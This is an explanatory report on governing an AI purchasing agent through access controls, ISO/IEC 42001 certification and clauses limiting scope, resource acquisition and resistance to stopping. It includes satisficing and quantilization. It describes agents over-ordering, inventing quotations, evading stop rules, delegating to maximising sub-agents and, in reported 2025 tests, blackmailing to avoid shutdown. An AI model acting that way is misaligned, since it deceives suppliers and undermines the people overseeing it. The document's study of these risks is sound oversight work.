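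An assessor can check least privilege by comparing the agent's permissions with its task. Least agency is harder to check because people can reasonably disagree about how much autonomy a task needs. An assessor could ask the company to explain in writing why a script would not be enough, but that would test the company's reasoning rather than the agent.

China published seven standards in June 2026 for connecting agents with one another. Such standards matter to a company whose suppliers use their own agents, because agents from different developers need an agreed way to identify themselves and exchange messages. NIST's initiative has the same aim and is also meant to cement American dominance in the field. If the Chinese and American approaches diverge, a company with suppliers in both countries might have to support both.

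The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has had a focus group on agents since July 2026. Focus groups are open to people from outside the ITU's membership, and they prepare material that its formal study groups may later turn into standards. The group is unlikely to soon produce anything a company can put in a contract.

### A purchase that passes every check

For the purchase of monitors, an assessor's tests of these controls might look like this:

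| Control | Relevant specification | What an assessor could try |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | SPIFFE, SCIM | Connect a program that the company has not registered |
| Delegated authority | OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect | Place an order with no authorisation from the manager |
| Least privilege | Rich Authorization Requests, NGAC | Order a chair |
| Tool access | MCP | Use one supplier's token with another supplier |
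| Spending cap | Payment mandate | Spend $30,001, first in one order and then in several |
| Log | None specific to agents | Alter an entry and see whether anyone can tell |
| Revocation | SCIM, OAuth 2.0 | Place an order one minute after the manager withdraws permission |

The assessor can run these tests without understanding the model, and the results should stay valid if the company switches to another model. This is a considerable advantage over testing the model's resistance to prompt injection. A more capable model might still find a way around the controls, so the company would need to search for other routes around them and repeat the tests when its systems changed.

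But an agent can also do harm using only the access it should have. Suppose it has an offer of 200 monitors at $140 each and keeps looking for a lower price. Another approved supplier offers them at $120 each if the company agrees to buy all its monitors from that supplier for the next three years. The agent accepts the terms on the supplier's website and pays $24,000.

The agent used its own identity, with the manager's authority, to buy the right product from an approved supplier. It spent $6,000 less than the cap allows, and the log is complete. If the manager had to approve the order, the request might have shown only the price and the delivery date. Yet the company can't freely choose its monitors for three years, and that freedom is probably worth more to it than the $4,000 it saved compared with the earlier offer.

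Most of the security work would not cover this purchase. Nobody attacked the agent, so a classification of attacks does not apply. NIST intends its overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and the purchase harmed none of these. The purchase might count as a control incident under the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, but only if the company had at least an implicit policy against long commitments. One reader raised the general problem in a comment on the August post, objecting that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

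The company could add another access rule by negotiating standard terms with each supplier in advance and having its ordering system reject any others. This rule would prevent the three-year commitment, and an assessor could test it. But it would also block a free two-year warranty unless somebody had thought to allow it, and it would not prevent the next unforeseen bad bargain. The manager could instead tell the agent not to accept "unreasonable" conditions. This would cover far more cases, but an ordering system cannot enforce it, and two assessors might disagree about whether the agent had complied.

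## Running an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for agents

Even where software cannot screen out unreasonable conditions, the company can decide who judges what is unreasonable, record those judgments, and periodically check whether the agent's purchases match them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for this kind of work. As a management-system standard, it applies to the organisation, not the agent. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it, including the vendor of the purchasing agent and the company that bought the agent.

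### The clauses and the controls

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a guide from a training company, summarises them roughly as follows:

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, who has a stake in its AI and what they expect, then decide which activities the system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Have senior managers approve an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
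| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, and set measurable objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and keep documents under control |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments regularly and after major changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits, and have senior managers review the system |
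| 10. Improvement | Fix what goes wrong, remove the cause, and keep records |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, so a company that already follows either can fit AI into its existing audits and meetings. ISO/IEC deliberately left specific guidance on management processes out of the standard, so the company chooses, for example, its own method of rating risks.

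Annex A adds 38 controls in nine groups, on matters such as policies, data and third parties. Some are fairly concrete. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Gap Analysis* (2025), a plain-English checklist from a British certification body, paraphrases the control on event logs as covering times of use, input data and outputs outside the expected range. Others are looser, such as the advice to include human oversight "at critical stages". None of the 38 is specifically about agents. The closest thing to an autonomy level is "level of automation", which Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists among the risk sources in Annex C. Companies don't have to follow that annex, because it is only informative.

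A company can exclude controls on the standard's list and add its own. It must compare its choices with the list and write a statement of applicability, which sets out the controls it needs and justifies including or excluding each one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes this statement as the auditor's primary starting point.

The standard also requires two separate assessments. The risk assessment covers what could help or hinder the organisation in meeting its AI objectives, such as the purchasing agent ordering unwanted monitors. The AI system impact assessment covers effects on individuals, groups and societies. For example, a small supplier might turn away other customers to hold stock for the agent and then lose the sale. That may cost the company nothing, so its risk assessment could easily miss it. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on impact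 assessments.

### One cycle for the purchasing agent

The company first decides what its management system will cover. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), a draft of the structure shared by ISO's management system standards, says the scope can be the whole organisation or a single function. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) recommends a scope statement that names the organisation's role, the activity and its boundaries, and the version of the statement of applicability. The company might write: "The AI management system, acting as an AI user, for the agent that the office team uses to buy equipment from approved suppliers, in accordance with Statement of Applicability revision 1."

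The company then lists the interested parties and their requirements. The finance department wants orders to stay within budget, and suppliers expect any rival quotation that the agent mentions to be real. Clause 4 requires the company to decide which of these requirements its management system will address. If it includes the suppliers' requirement, "the agent shall not cite a quotation it has not received" becomes a rule of the system. The company can therefore use a standard clause to limit how the agent pursues its goal, but the clause does not require it to include this limit.

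For the risk assessment, the company considers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much it would matter. It might rate a wrong quantity as likely but minor, an invented quotation as unlikely but damaging, and a long commitment to one supplier as somewhere in between. It already has a payment cap, and it decides that a manager will also approve purchases of made-to-order goods and a colleague will read 20 of the agent's emails each month.

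When the company compares these choices with Annex A, it notices that staff have no way to report concerns, and adds one. It excludes the controls on preparing training data because it does not train the model, and records that reason. A senior manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risks. Based on the impact assessment, the company also requires the agent to tell suppliers when a reservation is provisional.

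In May, the manager asks for 200 monitors for no more than $30,000. The agent accepts an offer of $140 each, then notices that the budget would cover a few more and orders 214, for $29,960. The order is within the payment cap, so it goes through. The manager is pleased to have the extra monitors and doesn't report them.

In September, an employee from another department carries out the internal audit. She traces 20 orders from the original request to the delivery note and finds the 14 extra monitors. They count as a nonconformity if the company wrote "buys the quantity requested" in its January description of the agent's intended use, because the agent then broke a requirement. The auditor has much less to cite if the company wrote only "stays within the approved budget".

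She might have some argument. ISO/IEC defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement, and a requirement can be "generally implied" by custom or common practice. Most people would agree that a request for 200 monitors implies no more than 200. A common practice on whether the agent should keep negotiating after a good offer would be harder to establish, because companies differ.

Returning the 14 monitors would correct the mistake, but corrective action in the ISO/IEC sense has to eliminate the cause and prevent a recurrence. The company finds that its ordering system checks the cost of an order but not the quantity, so it adds a quantity limit and searches earlier orders for the same problem. It also reminds the manager to report spares that nobody asked for. Three months later, it checks that the new limit has worked. It keeps a record of each step. It also revises the risk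 assessment, which had treated wrong quantities as typing errors and not considered that the agent might choose to use up the budget.

### What an outside auditor would ask for

An auditor from a certification body would look at much the same material, with less time and less knowledge of the office:

| Evidence | What the auditor might ask | What would be a nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | What has changed since the latest version? | The company added a fifth supplier in March without reassessing the risks |
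| Statement of applicability | Why did the company exclude these controls? | It excluded event logs and gave no reason |
| Event logs | Can you trace these ten orders? | Two of them have no record of who authorised them |
| Competence | What training has the approving manager had? | The manager took over in June and has had none |
| Internal audit | Who carried it out? | The manager audited orders that the same manager had approved |
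| Corrective action | What happened after the over-order? | The company returned the monitors but never looked for the cause |

The auditor could raise all of these without judging how well the agent buys monitors. A company with no risk assessment would fail even if its agent had never made a mistake, and the company that bought 14 extra monitors could pass because it documented its response well. This makes sense for a management-system standard, but a customer who sees only the certificate may not realise it.

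Auditors also work from samples. Suppose the agent places 480 orders a year and invents a quotation in five of them. An auditor who picked ten orders at random would have about a one in ten chance of including any of the five, and would still have to recognise the quotation as false. The company has more chances to catch the problem because it reads emails every month.

### How certification works

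ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certification bodies, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the company does what the documents describe and whether the system works. A nonconformity is "major" if it affects the system's capability to achieve its intended results, and the certifier must verify that the company has dealt with it before issuing a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only needs to accept the company's plan for dealing with it.

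Certificates run on a three-year cycle with annual surveillance audits, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an online summary. An agent's vendor might replace the underlying model several times between audits, so the company has to reassess the risks itself each time, and the next auditor can only check whether it did.

*Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) adds rules specific to AI. It covers auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, the length of audits, special audits and the suspension of certificates. Accreditation bodies can use it to assess the certifiers. It also explains how a management-system certificate can support a separate certificate for a product.

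In the final draft, ISO/IEC based the length of an audit on the number of people involved in the AI's life cycle, adjusted for other factors. Headcount is a sensible starting point for an audit that consists largely of interviews and reviews of records, but it fits agents less well because three people might oversee an agent that places 40 orders a month or one that places 40,000.

ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard it supports. Some companies already had ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by then. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 covering four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work; Textract, which reads documents; and Transcribe, which transcribes speech. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

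A company buying an agent needs to know which services the vendor's certificate covers. A certificate for the vendor's transcription service is no evidence of how the vendor manages its purchasing agent. Even a certificate that covers the agent doesn't show whether the company using it has set a sensible budget or trained its managers, because it relates only to the vendor's management. Before relying on a certificate, the company should ask for the scope statement and, if the vendor will share it, the statement of applicability, since the vendor may have excluded a control that the company cares about.

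### The American framework and the European draft

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. There is no certificate for following it. A company could use the framework to decide how to measure an agent's mistakes and ISO/IEC 42001 to organise the work. NIST has published a table that matches the framework to the clauses of the standard's final draft.

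One item in NIST's framework bases the amount of risk management on the organisation's own risk tolerance, and the matching ISO/IEC clauses share this weakness by letting the organisation set its own criteria. The two differ more on political issues. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue.

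Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the European draft prEN 18286 is meant to support Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. That system must include procedures for testing the AI system before, during and after development, monitoring it once customers are using it, and reporting serious incidents. CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee is writing the standard, and the draft went out in October 2025 for public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and comment.

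A provider that follows Article 17 writes its own procedures but cannot choose their purpose, because the Act sets the requirements its system must meet. This partly addresses the complaint that companies assess their own work. It does not help much with the purchasing agent, which the Act does not class as high-risk.

Europe is also adopting ISO/IEC 42001 itself. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition of the European version. Adoption as a European standard does not by itself mean that a company following it is presumed to comply with the AI Act.

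SC 42, the committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001, has done little on agents that a company could use. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) lists new work on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 and on reporting AI incidents, both of which could help companies that run agents. The highlights of the May 2026 meeting of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, include an advisory group on the metaverse but nothing specific to agents (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). This is weak evidence, because SC 42 could start a project that the highlights don't mention. JTC 1 also planned a survey for summer 2026 on what it should standardise in future.

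### Can a certified company have a badly behaved agent?

A management system can appear to be in order while an agent behaves dishonestly, and the standard's structure makes this fairly easy. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the organisation sets its own AI objectives. Suppose a company adopts the clear, measurable objective "reduce the average price of equipment by 5%". An agent that invents rival quotations would help to meet it, and senior managers would see at the annual review that the target had been achieved. Unless somebody had identified false quotations as a risk, an auditor could find the objective, the measurements and the review all in order.

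Under the rules in ISO/IEC (2021), a management-system standard must not include specifications, test methods or performance levels (the "setting of limits") for the organisation's products or services. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore could not have required a vendor's agent to stop after one acceptable offer, or to keep false statements below some rate. Those requirements would have to go in a different kind of standard.

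This rule makes sense because the same text has to suit a hospital that uses AI to read scans and an office that uses it to buy toner, and no performance level would suit both. If the committee had been allowed to set limits, it would probably have set very weak ones or produced a standard that few organisations could use.

Supporters of management systems can also reply that a company has to write its limits down before anyone can hold it to them. Because the company had a system, somebody had described the agent's intended use, somebody else had compared that description with the orders, and the company had to explain the difference. Otherwise, the manager who liked the spare monitors would probably have remained the only person who knew about them. If an agent caused a serious loss, the system's records would also help a court or insurer work out who had known what.

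Two of the controls could help uncover invented quotations. ISOQAR describes one that gives employees and contractors a confidential way to report concerns, with protection against reprisals. Another lets users and outside parties report adverse impacts. A supplier who hears that a competitor has offered monitors for $120 may know that the competitor does not stock them. If the agent's emails included an address for complaints, the supplier could report the false quotation to the company.

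ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have a long record of how much difference certification makes in practice, but researchers have studied older standards. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far more likely to survive, and among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of injuries did not fall.

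Injuries are a closer comparison than sales for the harm an agent might do to other people, because sales mainly measure what is good for the company. The result for injuries was much weaker, though ISO 9001 is not mainly about safety. The matching also cannot rule out that better-run companies were more likely to seek a certificate.

The environmental standard ISO 14001 is a closer test, because pollution falls on people outside the company. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major pollution sources under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for past emissions and compliance and tried to account for which facilities chose to join. This is encouraging, since ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets an organisation set its own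 objectives. But unlike an office purchasing agent, these facilities had a regulator and legal limits on their emissions.

The number of breaches is an awkward measure for studies of information security, because a company with a good security system may detect and report breaches that another would never notice. Studies of ISO/IEC 42001 will have the same difficulty. A certified company that reads its agent's emails every month will probably record more misconduct than one that never reads them.

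The best evidence on outside auditors comes from a trial of pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked on with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the normal system, in which plants chose and paid their own auditors, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59%.

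For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

Companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also choose and pay their certifier. Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006 has requirements on conflicts of interest, so the problem may well be smaller than it was in Gujarat. A large customer could reduce it further by choosing the certifier itself and paying a second auditor to recheck some of the work. But the auditors in Gujarat had a numerical limit to measure against, while an auditor visiting the company that buys monitors can check the agent's conduct against a limit only if the company has written one.

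## Drafting a rule that limits how an agent pursues its goal

The company's agent has already bought 14 monitors nobody asked for, and it could also invent price quotes or commit the company to one supplier for years. The company needs clauses that forbid such conduct in advance, that an assessor could check, and that still allow the agent to buy monitors.

### What the existing texts leave to the operator

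The closest official text is the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. Under this guidance, a breach of the operator's limits or oversight is a control incident only if the agent's actions were significant and "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If hidden text in a supplier's email made the purchasing agent order 400 monitors, the agencies would treat the order as instructed, so it would not make the episode a control incident. If the agent ordered 400 without such prompting, to make sure that enough arrived, the episode might well be one. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company.

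The agencies advise stating a task's scope and bounds but do not suggest what the bounds should be, so much depends on the operator. If two companies run the same agent and each ends up with 14 spare monitors, either could call the purchase a control incident only if it had at least an implicit policy against spares. Leaving the bounds open is sensible in guidance meant for every kind of task, but it gives someone drafting a clause no bounds to copy.

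OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives a drafter more to copy. It requires an agent and its user to share an understanding of the agent's scope: which sub-goals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. It suggests recording the scope in a form with fields such as the allowed tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, plus free text for anything else. Every scope must include a shutdown timer. In one example, an agent confirms a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for the reservations before booking a business trip to London.

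That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, though the summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention scopes. The document describes what OpenAI intends for its own models, so it is not a standard for other developers' agents.

### A bounded target does not bound the means

The simplest limit is a fixed target, such as "obtain 200 monitors by Friday" instead of "obtain as many monitors as possible". It gives the agent a point at which it can finish, but it does not restrict what the agent does to make sure of reaching that point.

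Suppose that one order for 200 monitors has a 0.95 chance of arriving on time. If the agent places a second order with an equally reliable supplier, and the two suppliers' delays are independent, both orders will be late with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of having at least 200 monitors on Friday rises to 0.9975. A third order raises it to 0.999875. An agent that maximises its chance of meeting the target would therefore keep ordering, even though the target stays at 200. In practice, a strike at a port could delay every supplier, so a second order would help less, but it would usually still help a little.

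A budget only partly solves the problem. At $140 a monitor, two full orders cost $56,000, which the $30,000 cap would block. Reservations are free, so the agent could still reserve stock with every supplier on the list.

The company could instead tell the agent to accept the first plan with at least a 0.9 chance of success. Placing a single order has a 0.95 chance, so the agent has no reason to place another. This is satisficing, an idea the economist Herbert Simon developed to describe how people make decisions with limited time and information. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies it to software agents and treats budgets and the decision to stop as part of pursuing any goal with limited resources.

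The 0.9 rule removes the pressure to over-order, but it does not exclude harmful plans. Inventing a rival quotation to get priority delivery might have a 0.93 chance of success. If the agent considers that plan first, following the rule means carrying it out.

The company should also set the threshold on the probability of having at least 200 monitors, rather than on the expected number. A plan with a 1% chance of delivering 20,000 monitors and a 99% chance of delivering none would meet a threshold of 200 expected monitors. The threshold should not be too high either. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a study of a simple learning rule, found that exploration continues when the level that counts as satisfactory is too high. A purchasing agent told to find monitors at $90 might likewise keep searching until somebody stopped it.

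### Five candidate clauses

For the 200 monitors, the company might start with this draft:

1. *Resource cap.* The agent shall not commit more than $30,000, work on the task after 5 p.m. on Friday, or use more than $50 of computing.
2. *Stopping rule.* Within two hours of receiving an offer that meets the request, the agent shall accept it, release any reservations and seek no further offers.
3. *Acquisition ban.* The agent shall not obtain accounts, permissions, stock or other resources that the task does not need.
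4. *Side-effect limit.* The agent shall change nothing outside the company's list of authorised changes.
5. *Duty to stop.* When an authorised person tells the agent to stop, it shall start nothing new, and it shall do nothing to prevent or delay a stop.

An assessor can check compliance with the resource cap using payment records, a clock and the bill for running the model. The payment account already enforces the spending limit as an access control. The limits on time and computing also prevent the agent from negotiating for a week to save $20.

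An agent could stay within the cap by shifting spending and work to places where nobody measures them. The deal that commits the company to one supplier for three years costs only $24,000 today. Asking a dozen suppliers for detailed quotations uses little of the agent's computing but takes up many hours of the suppliers' staff time. The agent could also pass work to sub-agents that each have a $50 allowance. A better cap would count future commitments and sub-agents' spending, and limit the number of enquiries.

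The stopping rule prevents both the dozen extra emails and the second order. To check compliance, the assessor would look at what the agent did after the first acceptable offer reached its inbox. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark of agents that exceed their authority, includes a similar failure, continuing past the intended time for a task, as one of four kinds of overreach. The other three involve data, tools and scope.

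The agent can evade the rule by making sure its trigger never occurs. If the trigger were a "confirmed order", the agent could delay confirming while it haggled. Because the trigger in the draft is an "offer", the agent could ask suppliers for informal prices and never request an offer. The company might therefore define an offer as any message that states a price, a quantity and a delivery date.

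Companies that want their agent to haggle can use the same clause with different numbers. One company could allow five more enquiries over four hours after the first acceptable offer, while another allows none. A standard could require every purchasing agent to have a stopping rule with a defined trigger, a maximum number of further enquiries and a time limit, and let each buyer set the figures. This modest requirement would give an assessor something definite to check.

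The stopping rule also needs to cover failure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that most agents had a strong "compulsion to act", and that explicitly allowing them to quit made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. The company could add: "If no offer meets the request by noon on Thursday, the agent shall report this and stop."

Compliance with the acquisition ban is harder to measure. An assessor can list the agent's accounts, permissions and reserved stock before and after the task, but has to decide which of them the task needed. The ban should prevent the agent from reserving stock with three suppliers or opening a line of credit. But a second reservation raises the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.9975, so the agent could truthfully record that the reservation made the purchase more reliable. The agent could also avoid acquiring anything itself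 by asking an employee to use her log-in on its behalf.

One solution is to call a resource unnecessary if the agent could have met the request without it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* uses this approach in its 648 tasks, each of which includes a useful unauthorised action and an authorised route to the same result. A test's designers know that the authorised route works, but during a real purchase nobody may know until afterwards. The company would therefore do better to list what the agent may acquire and have it ask about anything else. OpenAI similarly prohibits resource acquisition unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorise it.

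An assessor can test the duty to stop by measuring the time between the instruction and the agent's last new action, and by looking for any attempt to interfere. The duty prevents an agent from completing another order after a spending freeze. Developers already write similar duties for their models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI, and OpenAI requires sub-agents to respect stop-work requests. In fictional scenarios that Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic has since changed its safety training.

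An agent could obey every stop instruction immediately and still make stopping useless, for example by choosing non-refundable terms early or scheduling emails to go out later. The company could address this with a rule that stopping the agent shall never cost more than $500 before it places the final order. An assessor could then stop simulated purchases at random moments and add up the costs of each stop.

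A bounded target may make this duty easier to meet. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent that maximises its goal will treat possible human override as an obstacle to manage. It accepts that an agent that gains nothing more above a threshold may never do so. But it says this exception does not cover all satisficers, because mathematical results by Turner and Tadepalli also apply to some decision rules that do not maximise.

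### Counting side effects

The side-effect limit has the most research behind it, and the simplest way to measure compliance is to compare the changes an agent makes with the changes the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for office work with email, calendars and support tickets. It specifies the authorised changes for each task. Software then records every change the agent makes, removes the authorised ones and a few for routine bookkeeping, and counts the rest as collateral damage. For example, if a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and it also cancels the series, the extra cancellation counts.

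Across 201 tasks and 11 models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal included at least one unauthorised change. Most of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before changing anything. Without those tasks, the figure for successful runs falls to 4.1%. Developers have since released stronger models than the ones in this test, such as GPT-5.4, so the rates may be out of date. The method is still useful because an assessor can apply it without judging what the agent meant to do.

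However, *Task Success Is Not Enough* points out that the comparison measures compliance, not harm. The comparison records which tool the agent used, what it changed and whether the change reached an outsider. If the company's list allows emails to four suppliers, an agent could invent a quotation in its emails to all four and still comply fully with the side-effect limit, because each email is an authorised change.

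*OverAct* (2026), which studies agents that use more tools than a request calls for, distinguishes what a user's literal words authorise from what that user would want. Exact lists of permissions substantially reduced the agents' excess activity without lowering their completion rate. But somebody has to write the list, and the manager cannot list in advance every permission the agent will need or every change that would be acceptable.

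Researchers have tried to avoid lists by measuring an agent's overall impact. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) defines one such measure, relative reachability, which compares the situations an agent can still reach after an action with those reachable from a baseline. The penalty is the average reduction in reachability, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains. An agent that broke a vase would incur a penalty because it could no longer reach a situation in which the room has an intact vase.

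Attainable utility preservation is a related measure that uses a set of side goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out its formula. For each side goal *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*a*) be the best score that the agent could still achieve on that goal after action *a*. Then

penalty(*a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(do nothing)|

The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

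task score − λ × penalty ÷ scale

where the scale is the sum of the side-goal scores after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. With invented scores, the choice between an ordinary order and the three-year deal might look like this:

| Option | Task score | Side goal: choose suppliers freely next year | Side goal: have money for other equipment | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
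| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Order at $140 each | 1.0 | 100 | 90 | 0.05 |
| Three-year deal at $120 each | 1.1 | 40 | 92 | 0.34 |

If λ is 0.1, the deal scores higher than the ordinary order, 1.066 to 0.995. If λ is 1, the ordinary order scores higher, 0.95 to 0.76. If λ is 25, both score below zero and the agent buys nothing.

Overman and Bayati list three limitations of the original method. It requires calculating the best attainable score for every side goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it does not guarantee how often the agent will do something undesirable. In the example, a wide range of values for λ gives a good answer, but only because the side goals were chosen with hindsight about the three-year deal. An invented quotation would barely change the best attainable score for either side goal, so it would incur almost no penalty.

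Krakovna and colleagues show that a poor choice of baseline or measure can create bad incentives. If the penalty compared the office with how it was on Monday, for example, the agent would have a reason to prevent a colleague from rearranging the desks. According to *Low impact agency* (2023), relative reachability and attainable utility belong to one mathematical family, but relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts changes in either direction. Only attainable utility would penalise an agent for opening a line of credit, which gives it more options.

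No assessor could apply these formulas to an office purchase today, but the company can still use the idea behind them by adding this rule to the draft: "The agent shall accept no term that restricts the company's choices after delivery." This would block the three-year commitment and allow a free two-year warranty, while the rule against non-standard terms could not do both. The agent could ask about terms that remain debatable, such as a loyalty discount. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes similar research, in which a system asks a person which features of its surroundings it may change.

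### Can a satisficer become a maximiser?

Even a good set of clauses permits many plans, and the agent has to choose among them. If it accepts any plan that is good enough, it could accept one that turns it into a maximiser, an agent that always seeks the best possible outcome. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raises this objection.

Armstrong considers a satisficer, an agent that aims only to reach a set level of expected utility (the average value of outcomes, weighted by probability). If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is 9, it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. But a maximiser, which aims for the highest expected utility it can get, will always achieve at least as much as a satisficer. If the satisficer's own plan is complicated and it can easily rewrite itself, the simplest way to reach 9 may be to become a maximiser.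 Armstrong concludes that, without well-designed rules against this, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

A comment on the post gives an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected winnings are (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so her expected winnings would be (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9, which meets it.

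Other commenters replied that a satisficer whose present plan already meets the target has no reason to change. The counter-reply was that it has no reason not to change either. If both plans are good enough, the agent is indifferent, and its choice depends on a tie-breaking rule that nobody has specified. Neither side clearly won. The argument shows only that satisficing does not forbid maximising, not that satisficers usually end up doing it. For a purchasing agent, sending one order is much simpler than redesigning itself.

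The more realistic version, also raised in the comments, involves delegation. An agent that cannot rewrite itself can still build a helper that maximises, and the helper may keep going after the original goal is met. The purchasing agent could tell a sub-agent to "get the lowest price you can" and then wait. The company's draft should therefore apply every clause to sub-agents, as OpenAI does with its scopes. It should also forbid the agent to change its own target, the ability that distinguishes true autonomy in ISO/IEC's vocabulary.

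### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, a way of choosing actions that limits how far an agent can stray from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the proposal, which Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a trusted set of actions, such as the purchases experienced buyers make, weighted by frequency. It ranks the actions by how well they meet the goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks from those at random.

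Suppose the company has records of 1,000 purchases by its own buyers, and in one of them the buyer invented a price quote. In the worst case, the lie secured a price good enough to put that purchase among the best 100. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would then copy it with probability 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 for an agent that imitated the buyers at random. If the lie secured the best price, a maximiser would copy it every time.

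In general, dividing by *q* is the most that quantilizing can do to the probability of any action:

P(quantilizer chooses *a*) ≤ P(trusted set contains *a*) ÷ *q*

where the probability on the right is the action's share of the trusted set. Multiplying each action's probability by the harm it causes, and adding up, shows that the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted set. If buyers cause some serious harm once in 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes it at most once in 10,000. Over 5,000 decisions, that makes at most 0.5 expected events, compared with 0.05 for the buyers. If the decisions were independent and the risk was as high as the bound allows, the chance of at least one event would be about 39%. The company might tolerate that for a false quotation but not for a contract that could bankrupt it.

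The bound depends on some demanding assumptions:

- **The company knows how often the trusted actions cause harm.** To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 decisions without a single case. At 480 orders a year, collecting them would take 625 years, so a vendor would have to pool records from many customers.
- **The harm does not depend on a combination of separate choices.** If the agent quantilizes three steps of a purchase separately, and a disaster requires a particular choice at each step, the factors multiply and the bound becomes 1,000 times the buyers' rate. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.
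- **Actions have the same effects when the agent takes them.** A price enquiry is harmless when a buyer sends one a week, but an agent that sent one every minute could swamp a supplier.
- **Whatever the stated goal leaves out can make things much worse, but only better to a limited degree.** Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer offers the best guarantee in this case. If the omitted effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the trusted behaviour has any guarantee.

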